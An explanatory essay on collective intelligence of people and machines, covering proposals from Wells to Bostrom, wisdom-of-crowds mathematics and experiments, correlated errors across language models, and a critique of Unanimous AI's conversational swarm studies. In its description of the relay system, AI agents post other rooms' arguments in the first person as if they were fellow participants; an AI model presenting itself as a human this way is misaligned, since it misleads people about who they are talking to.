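# Collective intelligence formed by linking people and machines: does it amplify social intelligence or concentrate control?

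## What is a collective intelligence of people and machines, and who has proposed building one?

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2001, holds far more knowledge than any of its contributors. According to Francis Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea that humanity and its networks form one thinking system, the English version had over 3 million articles by 2010, and there were smaller versions in more than 200 other languages. Much of this growth happens without anyone assigning tasks. One person writes three lines about a river, a reader adds its length, and someone else corrects the length. Heylighen calls this stigmergy: the trace one person leaves in a shared medium prompts the next person to act.

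Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make judgements together. The members may be people, machines or both, and a group of people and AI systems is called a hybrid group. The machines that matter most here are large language models and AI agents. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it hold a conversation. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with limited supervision, using tools or messages, and today it usually has a language model at its core. Language models can not only store and sort what people write, as older software could, but also summarise it, answer it and pass it on to someone else, so a machine can now do much of what a human member does.

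For about ninety years, writers have proposed thinking systems that would span the whole human species. Supporters mostly argue that the linked group would think better than its members do now, while critics mostly worry about who would run it. These are separate claims, so evidence for one does not count against the other.

### The proposals

In *World Brain*, a collection of lectures and essays, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1938) proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia. He thought the world's universities had so little influence on its politics because knowledge, though plentiful, was unorganised. Every university and research institution would send its findings to a central organisation, where specialised editors and summarists would select and collate extracts with the approval of leading authorities. They would produce a standard set of twenty to forty volumes, continually revised,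 for libraries, schools, newspaper offices and ministries everywhere. He argued that people needed a common interpretation of reality before they could hope for more than accidental and temporary relief from their problems, though he did not claim that the encyclopaedia would solve any particular one.

Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, focused on working groups. In *Boosting Our Collective IQ*, Engelbart (1995) dated his commitment to 1951, when he pictured people collaborating at visual displays attached to a shared computer complex. His team then built such a system, the oN-Line System, at the Stanford Research Institute over 13 years. A commercial version, AUGMENT, ran for another 12 years and at its peak networked more than 20 mainframes across the United States. Engelbart reported that the system transformed how people did knowledge work, but this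 is the inventor's own account, and he did not compare its users with groups that worked without it.

His later definition is more useful than his verdict. In *Augmenting Society's Collective IQ*, Engelbart (2004) described a community's "collective IQ" as its ability to understand complex, urgent problems, find possible solutions, choose among them, carry out the choice and adjust when something goes wrong. Tools supply only part of that ability, and the rest comes from what he called the Human System, meaning vocabulary, roles, rules of conduct and methods of cooperation. On this view, a group that buys new software but keeps its old habits should expect little improvement.

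The biologist Gregory Stock thought the collective already existed. His book *Metaman* (1993) treated humanity and its technology as a single organism, with people as its cells and growing transport and communication networks as its arteries and nerves. Stock expected the organism to keep growing and to protect people from natural disasters such as floods and famines. One reviewer, Patric Hedlund, cited the Yugoslav wars to argue that such an organism might be aware that it was harming itself and still fail to stop.

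Heylighen calls his own version the global brain. His *The Global Brain FAQ*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it as the intelligent network that all people form together with their computers and communication links. In 1996, he and his student Johan Bollen proposed an algorithm to make the web learn the way connections between brain cells do. If a user visits two pages in quick succession, the system strengthens the link between them, or creates one. Each page displays only the links above a minimum weight, so unused ones fade. A software agent, in the older sense of a program that acts as its user's delegate, can then start from pages the user likes and follow the strongest links to find relevant documents that contain none of the user's search terms. Beyond better searching, Heylighen hoped for benefits such as easier global consensus and faster responses to epidemics and pollution.

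The same circle later extended the idea from information to the economy. *The offer network protocol* (2016), from the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, proposes a self-organising system that would match the offers and needs of people and machines. The concept came from the mathematician Ben Goertzel, who wanted an economy built on direct matching instead of the accumulation of money. *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* predicts that the main uses of the internet will merge into a "single, universal system" for coordinating everything that people and machines do.

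Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the most demanding definition. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Firms, governments and sciences are already collective intelligences, so the new system would have to far outperform all of them. Bostrom did not specify how the intellects should be linked. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises two ways to improve such a system, adding more intellects or organising them better, and explains that collectives do best on work that splits into parts. Adding people helps little when the work does not split. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only slightly sooner than one person would, whereas one person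 working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time.

Readers of the guide disagreed about how much organisation limits the gain. One claimed, from four lists of significant advances, that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 because scientists cannot absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier problems. The exchange took place in a comment thread, without published data, and one participant conceded that the known facts fitted either explanation. If attention is the bottleneck, adding members achieves very little unless better links help them absorb each other's work.

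The most literal proposal came from Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation. In 2016 he gave the name "meta-intelligence" to a future entity that people and AIs would form by connecting brain to brain through the cloud, sharing thoughts and knowledge directly. He compared the step with the first multicellular life, when cells that had lived alone joined into bodies that could do things no single cell could. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin had used the same comparison in 1977, as Heylighen records, when he predicted a global "superbeing" whose human members would communicate through directly connected nervous systems. (Whether brain links can work on anything like this scale is a separate engineering question.)

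Enthusiasts of the analogy tend to overlook that a cell in a body has given up living on its own. According to Heylighen, evolutionary biologists consider such mergers rare because they require control mechanisms that stop some members from living off the work of others. A merged humanity would presumably need such mechanisms too, and someone or something would have to operate them. The metaphor was already political in ancient Rome, where the consul Menenius Agrippa told the rebelling common people that hands should not revolt against the other organs, or the whole body would perish. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian sociologist who did most to develop the comparison between society and an organism, saw that it fails because an animal's consciousness sits in one small part of it, while a society's is spread through all its members. A society would therefore wrong its members if it sacrificed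 them the way a body sacrifices skin cells.

### Five kinds of link

The proposals differ most in what passes between the members.

| Link | What a member sends | What comes back | Nearest early proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled judgements | A vote, an estimate, a rating or a record of clicks | A total, an average or a ranking | Heylighen and Bollen's learning web |
| Relayed conversation | Remarks in a small discussion | Points that software carries over from other discussions | None close |
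| AI-assisted deliberation | Opinions, and reactions to drafts | A summary, or a statement the group might accept | Engelbart's discussion teams |
| Agents acting for people | Goals and preferences | Completed tasks, purchases or bargains | The offer network |
| Direct brain connection | Neural signals | Signals from other brains or from machines | Turchin's superbeing, Diamandis's meta-intelligence |

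Engelbart wanted specially trained people to follow a community's ongoing discussion, work out the structure of its arguments and keep an up-to-date account of the problem. A language model can now attempt that job for thousands of participants at once. Relayed conversation is newer, and its main example is the conversational swarm, in which AI programs pass points between small groups that are all discussing the same question. Wikipedia mixes pooled judgement with deliberation, since a page keeps only what other contributors have let stand. Bostrom's definition would cover any of the five links, and Stock's organism is too general to match to a particular one.

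The further down the table a system is, the harder it is for members to check what it did with their contributions. Anyone with the ballots can recount a vote, but checking a summary of ten thousand comments requires reading many of them. A person whose agent negotiates a bargain may never learn which better ones it passed over.

### What would count as amplification

Amplification means that a group does better than a stated baseline. Common baselines are the group's average member, its best member, and the same members pooled by a simple vote or average. The same result can count as amplification against one baseline but not against another.

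Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100 kg crate. They guess 80, 98 and 140 kg, so their errors are 20, 2 and 40 kg, and the average error is about 21 kg. The average of their guesses is 106 kg, an error of 6 kg. If they then discuss the question on a new platform and settle on 104 kg, the platform's maker can truthfully advertise that the group is about five times as accurate as its average member, although the member who guessed 98 kg did better alone.

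Simple pooling is usually the right baseline for judging an elaborate link, because it takes almost no effort and already removes much of the error. Comparing the group with its best member is a harsher test, and partly unfair when nobody could have identified that member beforehand. But the test is unavoidable for a hybrid group, because if the best member is an AI system that anyone could consult alone, the group has to outperform it to justify the time of the people involved.

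Some proposers did set themselves a baseline. Thomas Malone, who founded MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, told the management magazine strategy+business that a conversation with the novelist Vernor Vinge had persuaded him to take up the subject, and he credited Engelbart with having talked about it long before. According to *Thomas Malone*, a profile by the MIT Industrial Liaison Program, his question is how to connect people and computers so that they act more intelligently "than any person, group or computer has ever done before". That is close to Bostrom's standard and nearly as hard to meet. What Malone has measured is more modest. He and his colleagues found a single statistical factor that predicts how well a group will do across a wide range of tasks, and they built a test for it. The factor compares groups with one another, so a group can score well on it and still do worse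 than its best member.

### What would count as concentration of control

Heylighen answers worries about freedom with an analogy to traffic rules. Everyone gives up the option of driving on the wrong side, and everyone can then travel further and more safely. The argument is sound as long as no driver can rewrite the rules, but in a linked group somebody usually can. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can change its rules. A control point is a place in the system where one party can change what the members see, discuss or decide. Even the minimum weight that a link needs before it appears in Heylighen and Bollen's learning web is a control point, because whoever sets it decides which connections millions of readers will find.

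Control points are everywhere, and most do no harm. Control is concentrated when a few people can change collective decisions against the members' considered wishes and the members cannot easily remove those people. To show that a system has reached this state, or is heading towards it, a critic has to name the party, identify a decision it can change, and explain why the members cannot easily remove that party. Most loose claims that tech companies control our minds lack this explanation.

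Principia Cybernetica Web says that no person, organisation or computer controls the global brain. The same page admits that it would be difficult to make the web's many servers agree on a common learning protocol, and mentions the shortcut of using one huge central database to record all the links and their weights. Heylighen disliked this shortcut and expected it to be short-lived, but whoever kept the database would be an operator with a very large control point. On the question of removal, he answers that the global brain would cease to exist if people stopped using it. That is true if everyone leaves together, but the page also says that a person or country that stays outside will fall behind until they have to join, so the right to leave does little to restrain an operator.

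A collective intelligence could escape its members' control without anyone else gaining control of it. Heylighen compares the global brain to a market, and markets have booms and busts that no one chose. Some writers expect this loss of control to happen with networks of AI agents that become generally intelligent as a whole.

Another argument, which Heylighen attributes to the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, is that concentrated control turns out benign. A warlord who seizes a community to exploit it has to make it thrive, by suppressing abuses and protecting it from attack, or rival warlords will push him aside. This is a plausible account of how states came to provide order. But the warlord is under pressure only because he has rivals, so an operator without rivals would have no such pressure to benefit the community.

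Wells's encyclopaedia shows how one system could both amplify social intelligence and concentrate control. If it had worked exactly as he hoped, a reader in any town could have looked up the best current account of any subject, with references to the primary sources, and would have been better informed than the average citizen had ever been. That is amplification against the first baseline, and probably against the scattered universities as well. The named party would be the directorate, which would decide which accounts went into the standard volumes, and so what schools taught and what journalists checked their facts against. Wells himself explained why the directorate would be hard to remove. Having drawn in most of the original sources, the encyclopaedia would be "in effect a world monopoly", with revenue beyond the reach of any private publisher, so dissatisfied readers would have no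 rival to turn to. Wikipedia's licence, by contrast, lets anyone copy the whole text and start again elsewhere.

Wells wanted specialists to be able to criticise how the encyclopaedia presented their subjects. He suggested that the organisation might be a network that kept duplicates of itself, and he rejected what he called a "knowledge dictatorship". He also foresaw that some of its early promoters might come to feel that they owned it and form a gang around it. He told his audience that recognising this danger was halfway to averting it, but he did not say what else would be needed.

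## Why can a group know more than its members, and what destroys the effect?

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of guesses that nearly 800 people at a livestock fair had made about the weight of a slaughtered ox. The median guess, the middle one when all are put in order, was very close to the true weight, a result now known as the wisdom of crowds. Galton had expected to find the crowd ignorant, according to *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation on how groups form beliefs.

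A group can know more than its members because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors offset each other. This can happen even if nobody in the group is wise or talks to anyone else. The effect weakens when something pushes everyone's guesses in the same direction, which a system that links people together can easily do.

### How pooling removes error

The social scientist Scott Page popularised the basic result as the "diversity prediction theorem" in his book *The Difference* (2007). For any set of guesses about a number:

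group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

A group's squared error is the square of the gap between its average guess and the truth. It equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. The average individual squared error is the average of the squared gaps between each member's guess and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, and it measures the group's diversity. The equation is true of every set of guesses, even if the guessers copied each other or share a bias. Since the variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average individual squared error.

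Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 90 and 130. Someone then tells all three that the answer is 120, and each moves their guess halfway towards it.

| | First guess | Guess after hearing "120" |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 80 | 100 |
| Member B | 90 | 105 |
| Member C | 130 | 125 |
| Group average | 100 | 110 |
| Average individual squared error | 467 | 217 |
| Variance of the guesses | 467 | 117 |
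| Group's squared error | 0 | 100 |

The announcement moved all three members closer to the truth, but it moved the group's estimate from exactly right to 10 too high. The average individual squared error fell by 250, but the variance of the estimates fell by 350, so the group's squared error rose from 0 to 100.

Diversity helps a group when its members are wrong in different directions, but not when they are simply more wrong, because a wild guess raises the average individual error as well as the variance. If Member C had guessed 220 instead of 130, the variance of the first guesses would have been almost nine times as large, but the average guess would have been 130.

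The same idea explains why very large crowds can be less accurate than expected. A person's error on a question has a private part, such as a slip of memory, and a part that other people share because they read the same newspaper or learned from the same textbook. Averaging removes the private parts but not the shared part, which is called correlated error. Its share of the total error gives the correlation, r, between any two people's errors.

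If each of N judges has an error with variance v, and every pair has correlation r, then the variance of their average error is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For M independent judges, it would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the crowd is worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 100 judges are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 judges are equivalent to about 10. With r = 0.5, 1,000 judges are equivalent to 2. As the crowd grows, M approaches 1/r but never passes it, so at r = 0.1 a crowd of any size is equivalent to no more than 10 independent judges.

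This matters for the proposals for planetary intelligence. Once a crowd reaches a few hundred people, adding members barely improves the accuracy of its average. Halving the correlation between their errors would nearly double the number of independent estimates the crowd is equivalent to. Linking people so that they all get the same information reduces that number, and makes the average less accurate unless the information is good enough to make up for the lost independence.

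### What happens when members see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether real people lose their diversity as easily as the three in the example. They divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six questions they could only estimate, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times in a private cubicle and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw no one else's estimates for two of the questions, the group's average for two others, and everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds for the last two.

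When students in groups of twelve saw what others thought, their estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The range of estimates also became a worse guide to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 0, when the truth lay outside the range, to 6, when it lay between the two middle estimates. Seeing what others thought lowered this score by about one point. The students nevertheless grew more confident.

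The choice of average mattered a great deal. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the ordinary mean of the students' first guesses was 2,644, because a few students had the wrong order of magnitude. The mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so limits the pull of the largest ones. It beat the individual guess in 77.1% of cases. (Page's equation still holds if one applies it to the logarithms.)

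The paper's title somewhat overstates its results, since the group's average did not get worse. The theorem implies that if diversity fell and the group's error stayed about the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Becker makes this point and cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed it. The students learned from each other, although the group as a whole gained nothing measurable.

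Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people could learn too little from seeing numbers alone. They asked 16 similar questions of undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, with 92 to 96 people in each of three conditions. In two conditions, groups of 8 to 10 had 90 seconds to discuss each question by online chat and give their reasons. Students' estimates were significantly more accurate after discussion on 75% of the questions, whereas students who answered twice on their own did not improve on any. These comparisons measure the typical individual's error. They confirm that members benefit from talking but do not show whether the group's average becomes more accurate, so they do not necessarily contradict the Zurich experiment.

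Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) measured both in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. As Becker describes the experiment, they recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. In each of 13 trials, 40 people formed a decentralised network, in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. Each person guessed alone, then twice saw the average of their neighbours' guesses and revised their own. Another 320 people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

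In the decentralised networks, the spread of guesses shrank by 43%, so people conformed here too. But the average individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12%, and the error of its mean by 10%. People who revised alone reduced their individual errors by only 3%, and their groups did not improve. In parallel networks with one highly connected member, the group improved or got worse depending on whether that member's guess pulled it toward or away from the correct answer.

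If everyone gave the same weight to their neighbours, a decentralised network would settle on its original mean. Instead, the mean improved because people who started further from the truth revised their estimates more. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41. This is partly because people with bad guesses tend to be further from their neighbours and so have more room to move, but a correlation of 0.25 remained after the researchers allowed for this distance. The more accurate people revised less, so the group's average moved towards their estimates even though nobody had identified them as experts.

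*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests taking people's resistance to others' opinions into account when combining their estimates, especially in crowds that share a bias. This makes sense where resistance reflects knowledge, but on a politically charged question resistance might reflect little more than pride.

### Why the experiments disagree

The shape of the network can't explain why the average improved in the American experiment but not in Zurich. In Zurich everybody saw the same information about everybody else, so those groups were decentralised too.

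Part of the answer is probably that the Zurich experiment was too small. It had 12 groups, each of which answered two questions in each condition. Becker fitted a model of social influence to data from earlier experiments and concluded that this was too little data to detect an improvement of the expected size. The groups' error did fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the skew in the guesses. The ordinary mean that students saw was usually too high, while the geometric mean of their guesses was slightly too low, so the feedback happened to move the geometric mean toward the true value.

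The improvement in the group's average is also less dependable than the 2017 result suggests. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals again became more accurate but the group's mean did not change appreciably. He could not rule out an effect too small to detect. Together, the studies give good evidence that seeing others' estimates helps individuals, but much weaker evidence that it improves the group's average.

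Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks, including the Zurich study and the 2017 one. They measured how heavy-tailed the first guesses on each task were, where a heavy tail means that a few guesses are enormous. Groups made smaller errors with evenly spread influence when the tail was thin, and with more concentrated influence when it was heavy. One absurd guess can ruin an average that counts everyone equally, but if a randomly chosen member has more influence, that member is unlikely to have made the absurd guess and will usually reduce its effect on the group.

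This qualifies the view in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) that centralisation is the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But the reanalysis assumes that any discussion concentrates influence more than no discussion does, and it evaluates groups by their ordinary mean. A group can limit the effect of absurd guesses by using the median instead, without giving anyone extra influence.

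### Are some groups better at everything?

Estimating a number is a narrow test of a group. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on human and AI networks and finds that the best arrangement depends on the problem. If each small improvement leads towards one best solution, densely connected groups do well because good ideas spread quickly. If many solutions look good but fall short of the best, sparser connections work better because members keep exploring instead of all copying the first decent idea. Adding searchers keeps raising the chance that somebody finds the best solution, whereas adding guessers, as Becker explains, brings the average closer to whatever bias the crowd shares.

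Some groups may nevertheless be better at tasks in general, as a single factor found in a 2010 study suggests. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris, Thomas Malone and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on mental tests.

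A group's score on the factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members or to that of its most intelligent member. Scores were higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation, and in groups with more women. If that is right, it supports Engelbart's claim that tools supply only part of a group's ability. A group could improve by changing how its members interact, without recruiting anyone more intelligent.

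In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reexamined the published data and doubted that the factor existed, arguing that it explained too little of the performance on individual tasks to count as a general factor. They also described ways such a factor could arise by accident. For instance, if a few groups make little effort, they will score badly on the puzzles, the brainstorming and everything else. Their scores alone will make the tasks look related, even if the tasks have only effort in common.

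Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) responded to doubts of this kind with much more data. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. The factor predicted how groups would do on tasks outside the test, and how a group worked together predicted the factor better than its members' individual skill did. A lack of effort could carry over to the outside tasks too, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. Woolley and Malone also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check. Groups that do well at one thing probably tend to do well at others, but these correlations between groups don't establish that an existing group would become more capable if software made its members take equal turns.

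### Does a shared AI model make everyone wrong together?

A language model that millions of people consult is similar to the person who announced "120". It can harm a group's judgement even if its answers are no worse than the members' own.

Suppose 1,000 people answer many questions, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. Everyone then moves halfway towards the answer of a single model, whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each person's expected squared error is now a quarter of what it was, plus a quarter of the model's. People therefore become more accurate on average if the model's squared error is less than three times a typical person's. But averaging the original answers would have cut the crowd's squared error to about a tenth of a typical person's, so the crowd gains only if the model's squared error is below about 0.3 times a typical person's. When the model's squared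 error is between 0.3 and 3 times a typical person's, everyone consulting it makes individuals more accurate on average and the crowd's combined answer less accurate.

On questions of established fact, a strong model may well be good enough to help the group too. But that is not a safe general assumption for forecasts, or for local matters where members have information the model lacks.

People could keep some of their independence by consulting different models if those models gave different answers, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they often don't. The study collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with a score near 1 for answers that are almost the same. In 79%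 of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

How striking these numbers are depends on what they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, though they describe this as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two writers answering the same request would look alike by that standard. They looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, and found that even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

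Some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for answers to the same request, under a setting meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a river in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time they collected from 15 newer models. The most effective rewordings of the request cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

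Neither team compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

A metaphor can't be wrong, however, so similar metaphors are only indirect evidence of correlated error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for it more directly in more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would coincide only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

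People who each pick a different leading model are less independent than they seem, and so are AI agents on a panel built from several models. Better models make fewer mistakes, which may well outweigh the loss of independence, but the mistakes that remain are the ones a second model is least likely to catch.

A group can easily protect a single decision by recording each person's answer before anyone consults a model, just as the experiments on social influence recorded guesses before participants saw one another's. This does not protect the sources people use to form their answers. Burton and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Can Reshape Collective Intelligence*, warn that people who get their answers from a chatbot have less reason to contribute to shared resources such as Wikipedia, which the models themselves learn from. They also warn that models may leave out minority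 views and give users a false impression of consensus. People who believe that everyone agrees are less likely to speak up, so the next model will have even fewer dissenting views to learn from.

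## Does conversation relayed by AI make large groups smarter?

A language model can carry people's ideas from one conversation to another, so that a large group shares what its members know. The main attempt to do this is Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a method that Louis Rosenberg and his company, Unanimous AI, introduced in 2023. The company also calls it Hyperchat AI and sells it through Thinkscape, a meeting platform.

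If 75 people share a 12-minute call and take equal turns, each speaks for less than ten seconds. In groups of five, each would get more than two minutes, but the fifteen groups would not hear one another's ideas. Unanimous AI's method addresses this problem by letting small groups talk separately while AI agents pass points between them. Groups that used the method have outperformed their average member in several tests. But none of those tests separates the effect of the relay from the effect of talking in small groups, which needs no AI.

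### How the relay works

Suppose 30 basketball fans have five minutes to predict whether Minnesota will beat Portland by more than five points. The system described in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) splits them at random into six rooms of five and puts an AI agent, called a conversational surrogate, in each one. Rooms usually hold four to seven people, because discussion gets worse in larger groups. In one room, someone mentions that Portland's best defender is back from injury. The agent there briefly records which outcome the remark supports, the reason, and how confident the speaker seemed.

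A central program, the Deliberative Matching Engine, chooses where to send the record. It tracks which arguments each room has heard and which team it favours, then picks the new argument that should challenge the room most. A room that favours Minnesota is therefore likely to get the remark about the defender. The agent in that room makes the point in the chat, in the first person, as though it were another fan.

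Nobody votes at the end. During the discussion, a language model reads each person's messages and estimates how strongly they support each option. In the basketball study there were four options, because the group had to choose a team and also whether to risk 10 or 20 points on it. The software averages everyone's estimated support and combines the averages into one score:

score = −2 × A20 − 1 × A10 + 1 × B10 + 2 × B20

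A20 is the group's support for risking 20 points on Team A, and the other terms are defined the same way. If support is 10% for A20, 30% for A10, 40% for B10 and 20% for B20, the score is −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.3. The score is positive, so the group's forecast is Team B. For a puzzle with unordered answers, the software picks the answer with the most support.

People who argue with more conviction therefore have more influence. That helps if they are better informed, but the students in the Zurich experiment grew more confident without their groups becoming more accurate.

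The design could protect some of the independence that groups need to pool ideas well. In *Collective Superintelligence* (2025), Rosenberg points out that a domineering speaker can take over only one room, and that 14 rooms start with 14 different first ideas instead of one. He compares the system to a school of fish, in which each fish senses only its neighbours, yet a warning about a predator still reaches the whole school. But a school of fish has nothing like the matching engine, which selects what each room hears from the others.

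### What the "IQ of 128" measures

Unanimous AI's best-known result comes from an intelligence test. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues gave groups of about 35 paid participants Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a pattern with a missing piece and eight options for completing it. The groups discussed each puzzle on Thinkscape for up to four minutes. Another 35 people took the test alone, as an online survey.

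The individuals got 45.7% of the puzzles right on average, and the groups got 80.5%. The gap was wider on the harder half of the test, where individuals scored 29.5% and groups 70.1%. To convert the groups' result into an IQ, the researchers set the individuals' average at 100 and counted each standard deviation of their scores as 15 points. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores were, was 18.6 percentage points:

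IQ = 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

The arithmetic is correct, but this IQ was calculated by comparing the groups with 35 people from a commercial survey panel, whereas an ordinary IQ compares a person with a large sample chosen to represent the population. If those 35 people had averaged 55% with the same spread, the groups' score of 80.5% would have given an IQ of 121.

The formula also compares groups with individuals, so a score of 128 means the average group did better than about 97% of people working alone would. It doesn't show how the groups compare with other groups of 35. A person's IQ is useful mainly because it helps predict how they will do on other tasks, but these groups took only one test. Even so, when Unanimous AI (2026) announced its 40th patent, it cited the figure as evidence that its technology amplifies the collective IQ of teams.

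### Was it the relay or the talking?

A better baseline for the groups is a simple vote, which Rosenberg and colleagues simulated from the survey answers. They drew tests at random, sorted them into six rooms of five or six, and took the most popular answer in each room, then the most popular answer among the rooms. Over 10,000 repetitions, the simulated crowds got 64.1% right, which the formula converts into an IQ of 115. The real groups did significantly better (p = 0.008).

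Voting in two stages makes the baseline a little too easy to beat. Suppose 35 people each have an independent 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. A single majority vote among all of them would be right about 89% of the time. If they voted in seven rooms of five and each room then counted as one vote, they would be right about 85% of the time, because a room that splits 3–2 counts as much as one that agrees 5–0. A single vote would probably have narrowed the gap between the simulated crowds and the real groups, but is unlikely to have closed it.

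The larger problem is that nobody in the simulation talked to anyone.

| Condition | Did people talk? | Did agents relay points? | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | No | No | 45.7% |
| Simulated two-stage vote | No | No | 64.1% |
| Groups on Thinkscape | Yes | Yes | 80.5% |
| Separate rooms that talk and then vote | Yes | No | Not tested |

Rosenberg and colleagues present the simulation as a way to assess what the AI agents contribute. But the groups on Thinkscape differed from the simulated crowds in two ways, and talking alone could have produced much of the improvement. Raven's puzzles suit discussion because a person who spots the rule can explain it and the others can check it against the picture. To measure the relay's effect, the researchers would have needed the condition in the last row. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) uses that kind of design,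 though its small groups consist of AI models.

Some evidence suggests that the groups did more than find the most popular answer. On one puzzle, a wrong answer led at first. The right one took the lead after 62 seconds, lost it, and pulled ahead for good after 106 seconds, so an early vote would have been wrong. For another puzzle, the researchers mapped how agents carried arguments for the right answer between rooms, including to rooms where nobody had yet argued for it. These examples show how the relay could help, but two puzzles are too few to establish how often it does.

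They also don't report how many groups took the test. Their strongest statistical result (p < 0.001) comes from comparing the groups with the average individual on each puzzle. This makes it unlikely that the groups were just lucky with the particular puzzles, but it is weak evidence of how well new groups would do.

Two other studies have the same gap. In the first, about 240 people in 47 linked rooms estimated how many gumballs were in a jar. According to Rosenberg, the linked rooms were off by 12%, compared with 25% for the pooled surveys and 55% for the average individual. That is impressive, but with only one jar it could easily have been luck.

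The second study used a better baseline. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues asked 25 to 30 football fans to pick players for a fantasy team within a fixed budget each week for 11 weeks. The fans first chose players alone and then discussed the choices on Thinkscape. Teams chosen through discussion averaged 86.8 points, against 77.2 for the median individual and 74.2 for a team made of the most popular choices. Discussion and popularity led to equal scores for 40 of the 55 positions, and discussion did better in 13 of the other 15.

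This time the researchers compared the groups with real votes by the same people. But the discussion was also everyone's second attempt at the problem, and a second attempt might have improved their choices even without discussion. Becker and colleagues controlled for this in their network experiment by having some people revise alone.

Unanimous AI has compared Thinkscape with ordinary chat, but its comparisons measured participation. Rosenberg and colleagues report that 48 people debating AI's effect on jobs wrote 51% more on Thinkscape than in a standard chat room, and that the gap between the most and least talkative members was 37% smaller. The study did not test whether the group's judgement improved. More equal participation might improve it, since groups with more equal turns have also scored higher on the collective intelligence factor.

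### What 50 basketball games can show

Forecasts are a harder test than puzzles, since nobody can look up the answer. In the basketball study, groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted 56 professional games over 12 weeks. They bet "against the spread", a handicap that bookmakers set to give each side a roughly equal chance of winning the bet. A coin toss should therefore be right half the time.

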